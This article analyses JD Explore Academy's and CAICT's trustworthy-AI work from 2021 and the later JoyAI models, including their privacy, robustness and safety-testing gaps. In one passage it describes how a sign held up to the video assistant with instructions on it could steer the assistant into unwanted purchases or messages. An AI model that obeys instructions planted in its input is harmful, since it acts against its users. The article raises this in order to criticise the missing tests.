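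CAICT launched its own programme, Trustworthy AI Evaluation, in April 2021 and invited Chinese companies to submit products. In an August 2021 analysis for MacroPolo, Matt Sheehan considered testing among the white paper's most promising ideas and took the programme as evidence that CAICT was serious. He argued that a good benchmark for explainability or robustness could both measure and encourage progress, as ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, had done for computer vision. He expected the first evaluations to be crude.

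The comparison with ImageNet works better for some characteristics than for others. Researchers can agree on a score for image labeling because a photograph of a cat has a correct label, but robustness has no fixed answer because attackers change their methods once they know the test. The academy's own protective noise for photographs did well in 2022 against the attack it was designed for, but later failed against simple JPEG compression. A robustness certificate would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a list of the attacks it covers.

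Insurance would cover harm that testing failed to prevent, such as when a company's AI injured someone or caused a loss. Companies with safer systems could in principle pay lower premiums. But insurers need to know how often systems fail and what the failures cost, and sixteen assessed systems were too few to show this. In 2021, most of the data that commercial AI insurance depended on did not exist. The white paper also calls for more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, which would help insurers by making it clearer who is liable.

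Sheehan also found that the Chinese definition of trustworthy AI is close to international ones. It aligns with the OECD's and almost exactly matches a framework the consulting firm Deloitte had published the year before. Sheehan took this as a sign that foreign debates about privacy and safety reach Chinese policymakers, though he doubted that such influence would stop the worst human rights abuses involving AI. Governments with similar principles can still apply them very differently, since they can all favour "controllable" AI but disagree about who should control it.

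### A second guide from JD

Three months after the white paper, eight JD researchers released a survey with a similar aim, *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*. The survey is best counted as JD's work rather than the academy's, though it is easy to confuse the two because all eight gave JD email addresses and none named a unit. Neither Tao nor Fengxiang He was among them. Bowen Zhou was the corresponding author, and the team of another author, Jinfeng Yi, belonged to JD Technology.

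Like the white paper, "Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices" follows an AI system from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. It covers eight requirements: robustness, generalization, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. Both papers omit value alignment, which was on Zhou's earlier list.

The survey is more useful to an engineer because it treats robustness more broadly than Tao's definition does. An attacker may fool a model or poison its training data, but a self-driving car can also fail because its designers tested it only in sunshine, and a very large image can make a recognition system freeze. The survey also distinguishes between measuring resistance to attack by trying attacks and measuring it by mathematical proof. If an attack succeeds by changing each colour value in an image by 5 steps, the smallest harmful change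 is at most 5 steps. If a proof shows that no change below 2 steps can fool the model on that image, the true limit lies between 2 and 5. Failed attacks alone do not prove that the model is safe, because a better attack might succeed.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that the requirements can conflict. A detailed explanation of a decision may reveal private data, and making a system fairer may reduce its accuracy or robustness for some groups. The academy's models, for example, lost accuracy through adversarial training. A company therefore can't hand each requirement to a separate team and expect the combined product to be trustworthy.

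### The passage on general AI

The white paper also discusses the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks rather than one job such as recommending products. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarise its advice as "taking a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence". Someone who read only this summary might conclude that a Chinese government think tank had recommended holding back on AGI research.

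In the white paper, CAICT and JD Explore Academy ask for early research on how to make general AI trustworthy, and also for work on possible ways to build it. The first request is cautious, since safety research would start before the technology arrives. But together the requests are closer to a call to prepare for general AI while building it than to a call to slow its development.

The rest of the framework would be hard to apply to a general-purpose system. A recommender has one purpose, so its designers can list the likely harms and its testers can try fake orders or compare groups of shoppers. People could ask a general-purpose system to do almost anything, including tasks nobody had thought to test. Its developers would have to rely much more on the system having acceptable aims in unfamiliar situations, a problem that value alignment would have covered.

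## The institute's place in Chinese corporate AI research

Trustworthy AI was always one of several subjects the academy studied. JD Tech's *JD.com Announces 2021 Technology Achievements* lists the white paper alongside ViTAE, a model for analysing images; Zhi Nu, a large language model; and QUDIO, a way of running a quantum computation on several devices in parallel. It also reports more than 220 papers at leading international conferences and more than 60 competition awards that year. These totals cover the whole company, including its warehouse robots and smart-city software, so they are a poor measure of the academy's own output.

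ViTAE had little to do with trustworthiness. Many image models cut a picture into patches and learn from scratch how the patches relate, which takes many training images. ViTAE has some useful assumptions built in, such as that neighbouring patches usually belong together and that a cat is still a cat when it appears larger. Tao was still promoting this work in a talk in November 2022, according to Peking University's *The 4th session of the Forum on Frontiers of Intelligent Science* (2022).

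### Who took over from Tao

Tao was still dean on the day of that talk, 24 November 2022. By August 2025 the dean was Xiaodong He, a JD vice-president (and a different person from Fengxiang He), according to Z Finance's *Yan Zhijie, former head of Alibaba Tongyi Voice, joined JD Exploration Research* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources. Tao could have left at any point in the more than two and a half years between those dates. The two people most closely tied to the trustworthy-AI group have both moved to universities. Tao is now a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Fengxiang He is at Edinburgh.

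The academy they left has organised its laboratories around kinds of data. Yan Zhijie, who had led speech research at Alibaba, came to run a voice laboratory. In May 2026 JD put Jiaqi Wang in charge of the language laboratory and Haoyang Huang in charge of the laboratory for images and multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data together. Both report to the deputy head, Nan Duan (段楠), according to the technology news site DoNews. None of the three laboratories focuses on trustworthy AI, though a small group working on it could exist inside one of them.

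Like JD, Tencent reorganised its AI research. Z Finance reports that it broke up Tencent AI Lab in April 2025 and moved the researchers into departments for language and multimodal models. Yan had spent about three months at the lab before joining JD. Chinese technology companies were competing hard for people who could build large models, so a research group on another subject would have struggled to keep its place even under its original leaders.

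### The turn to physical AI

In September 2026 JD presented a strategy for "physical AI", meaning AI that works through robots, cameras and other equipment. It planned a computing cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips with the chipmaker Moore Threads. Caixin's *JD.com Unveils AI Logistics Push With 100,000-Chip Cluster, Millions of Robots* (2026) reports that the focus on physical AI distinguishes JD from Alibaba and Tencent, and that JD was dealing with its first quarterly fall in revenue.

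The academy's part is JoyAI, a family of models for language, images, video, speech and robot control. 新智元's *重磅！力压Gemini，中国开源全新交互AI模型* (2026), an enthusiastic article about the launch, reports three yearly targets that Duan gave. By the end of 2026, JD wants a world-class model that responds in real time to every kind of input. In 2027 it wants to collect robot-training data on a large scale and lead the world in models for robots, and in 2028 it wants JoyAI to be widely used in homes and industry. None of the targets concerns safety, privacy or fairness.

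One of the new models, JoyAI-Echo WM, is a world model, which generates video and sound of a place and changes them as the user moves through it. A robot could use such a model to test an action before trying it on real objects. *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026), the paper on JoyAI-Echo-1.5, reports an average of 81.7 on a test of navigation through generated scenes, one point ahead of the best competitor, HiDream-O1-World. 新智元 gives the same score for Echo WM, so the two names probably refer to one model. HiDream's model scored higher on the part of the test that concerns physical behaviour, 72.1 against 70.6, which is a weakness for JoyAI's model because it is meant for the physical world.

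JD has also changed how it describes the purpose of its AI. In 2021 it cited the number of papers it had published. In 2026 Cao Peng, who chairs JD's technology committee as Bowen Zhou once did, told the conference that JD's AI was born in warehouses, production lines and delivery stations, not in papers, according to Caijing's *打造10万卡国产算力集群推出JoyAI世界模型，京东发布物理AI建设最新成果* (2026), which carries JD's publicity for the event.

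### Safety in the language model

JoyAI-LLM Flash, which JD released in April 2026, is a language model with 48 billion parameters (adjustable weights), of which it uses 2.7 billion at a time. Xiaodong He was one of its two project leaders. The technical report by Xue, He and colleagues, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), describes safety measures at several points in training:

- Before training, filters looked for personal identifiers in web pages and a classifier looked for content that JD's policy prohibits.
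- The example answers from which the model learned included a safety category.
- In the next stage, the model learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, and some of the questions concerned safety.
- When the team collected examples of the model's future work at a computer terminal, an AI judge scored each for safety, among other things, and the team dropped those with low scores.

JD did train for safety, but Xue and colleagues do not describe what the safety examples contained or give figures for how well any of these measures worked. The final evaluation has 18 benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics, programming, following instructions, long documents and the use of tools. None of them tests whether the model refuses to help with a crime, resists attempts to trick it into helping, or repeats personal data from its training. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning,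 in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. The team does not list safety among the areas covered in that stage, and without a test afterwards nobody can tell whether the effects of the earlier safety training lasted.

The privacy filter also works differently from the differential privacy in the academy's earlier research. A filter can remove a phone number or an identity-card number, but it will probably miss a forum post about "the pharmacist opposite the station whose son was arrested last week", which contains no such identifier but would let neighbours recognise the pharmacist. Differential privacy would cover that post too, because it does not depend on recognising a record as personal. But it would have been expensive for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Xue and colleagues may have had good reason to leave it out, but they do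 not discuss the choice.

### Privacy in a model that watches continuous video

JoyAI-VL-Interaction watches people, so it is a harder test of whether the 2021 privacy agenda carried over. Duan and Jiaqi Wang, who both hold posts at the academy, are corresponding authors on the June 2026 paper that introduced it. The model has 8 billion parameters, and JD has released it for anyone to download and adapt.

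*JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that, unlike most, doesn't wait for a question. It receives a video frame every second and each time stays silent, speaks, or passes a difficult task to another model while it keeps monitoring the video. Suggested uses include noticing that an elderly parent has fallen, watching security cameras for fire, and guiding blind people. 新智元 reports that JD showed glasses powered by the model for blind and partially sighted people at its conference in September.

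To be useful for hours, the system has to remember what it saw. In the version that Yao and colleagues tested, it keeps the last 100 seconds as images. It turns older stretches into written summaries, each covering 100 seconds, and holds five of these. It then condenses each group of five into a single block and keeps up to fifteen blocks, which reach back $15\times5\times100=7{,}500$ seconds, or just over two hours. For a camera in a kitchen, this would resemble a written diary of who came in, what they did and which pills they took. It would take up far less space than the video and be much easier to search, so a leak could do more harm. Developers can also replace the memory with one that lasts longer.

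The design has one real privacy advantage, which is that the model is small enough to run on cheap local equipment, so a family could keep the video at home. But when the system passes on a task, it sends a written question and some video frames to whichever model the developer has connected. That model may belong to another company, and a visitor to the home would have no way of knowing that the frames had been sent.

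Yao and colleagues do not address these problems in the main text. Their limitations section covers the model's size, its training data and the small scale of the evaluation. They report no tests of what the system reveals about the people it films and propose no way for those people to consent. They suggest that developers add a face-recognition module so that the assistant can recognise particular friends or relatives. Four years earlier, Fu and colleagues at the academy had designed their protective noise partly to keep people's photographs out of face-recognition training. Recognising a relative at a family's request is a milder use than collecting strangers' faces from the internet, but the relative may not have been asked for consent either.

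The techniques from 2021 would have helped only in part. Federated learning could let JD improve the model without collecting video from people's homes, and differential privacy could help protect the people in its more than four million training clips. Neither would protect the visitor, because the system records her while it is in use, after training. The white paper's management advice is relevant to her because it recommends assessing the risks at the design stage and telling people that an AI system is operating.

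The evaluation also leaves doubts about reliability. Five raters, all researchers on language models, compared the system with the video assistants of Doubao, a ByteDance product, and Google's Gemini. JD's model won 45 of 58 comparisons against Doubao and 51 of 58 against Gemini, including every one that involved monitoring and alerts. But there were only ten monitoring cases, and the rivals' designs put them at a disadvantage in these: Doubao checks the video for events only every few seconds, and Gemini responds only to questions. On a separate benchmark, Yao and colleagues report that their model scored 29 out of 100 for speaking when it should. That was the best of five systems, but still poor for a device meant to warn a blind person about a step. Its score for staying quiet when it should was 55, the worst of the five.

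The main text doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. Someone could trick the assistant by holding up a sign with instructions for it, much as an adversarial example exploits a weakness in an image classifier. Because the system can hand tasks to software that acts on the user's behalf, the trick might lead to an unwanted purchase or message. This is close to the robustness problem Tao's group worked on, and JD could have tested for it with just a few printed signs.

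No general policy fills the gap on JD's download page for the model. JD Open Source promises open technical decisions, promotion by merit and a code of conduct for contributors, but these rules apply to the people who write the software and don't cover the people on camera.

The same question arises with JD's plans for training data. According to Caijing, JD intends to collect more than 10 million hours of video of people at work and in other real settings within two years. Recording 10 million hours in that time would take 2,500 people filming eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The first public dataset, EgoLive, has 2,000 hours from places such as warehouses, homes and pharmacies. JD did not explain in its announcement how it gets permission from the people filmed. Even if an employee has agreed to wear a camera, the pharmacy customers it records may not have consented.

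### Ant Group, Tencent and CAICT's newer agenda

CAICT released a new white paper on trustworthy AI in July 2023, at the same Shanghai conference where it had released one with JD in 2021. Its partners were now Tsinghua University and the payments company Ant Group. The chapter outline in AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper* begins with familiar subjects, including robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy. Large models were changing the field by then, and the outline goes on to cover attacks on generative models and tools for testing them.

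JD's academy ran its own experiments on privacy and robustness up to 2022, which count for more as research than a co-written white paper. Ant's contribution is later and deals with the kind of model that JD now builds. Tencent's research institute has also published a report on the security and ethics of large models, which Jeffrey Ding mentions in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Tencent report uses an international security project's list of ten common weaknesses in language models, which CAICT later used too.

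Signed commitments would be another way to compare the companies. The AIIA issued safety commitments for AI developers in December 2024, but it is unclear whether JD signed them. A signature would still be weaker evidence than a published test result.

The official agenda had changed by 2025, when four people from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote CAICT's report on AI governance. It covers ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and criminals' use of freely available models. One example is KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that users could set up in under five minutes, although Ding cites an analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive. The report also lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. CAICT's 2021 white paper had left out value alignment, which Zhou had already named for JD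 in 2020.

CAICT's testing has been less ambitious. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, in which models state false things as fact, and so did the part of the governance report that Ding had read. All fifteen models in that test hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Hallucination is also the failure that JD's teams discuss most openly. Xue and colleagues trained their model against it, and Yao and colleagues admit that theirs sometimes invents things during live commentary, but neither team reports a separate hallucination rate.

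### Absorbed into products, or abandoned

Trustworthy AI may have stopped being a separate subject at JD because it had become part of ordinary engineering. JoyAI-LLM Flash has a privacy filter, a filter for prohibited content and safety examples in two stages of training. Outside JD, CAICT turned the white paper's characteristics into tests and later wrote a successor. A research group might reasonably disband once product teams and standards bodies have taken over its work.

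The other reading is that the work lapsed when Zhou, Tao and Fengxiang He left. The academy's laboratories now work on other subjects, and its targets up to 2028 do not include trustworthiness. Its most privacy-sensitive model was released with a suggestion that it could be used for face recognition, but there is no privacy test in the main text of its paper.

The second reading fits the academy better. The filters in JoyAI-LLM Flash are standard practice, and JD built them on an open-source toolkit. Neither model's published training methods draw on the academy's work on differential privacy, adversarial training or protective noise. In 2021 Tao thought the first task was to measure trustworthiness, but the JoyAI papers don't report such measurements. The first reading is stronger for the work on standards, but that work continued at CAICT, with Ant as the corporate partner.

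The departures may not have been the main cause, though. Tencent broke up its AI laboratory to focus on large models in the same period, and Tao had been dividing his time between trustworthy AI and models like ViTAE. If he had stayed, he might well have been building JoyAI too. JD could still quite easily weaken the case for the second reading by publishing refusal rates for its language model and a privacy assessment for the model that processes video.
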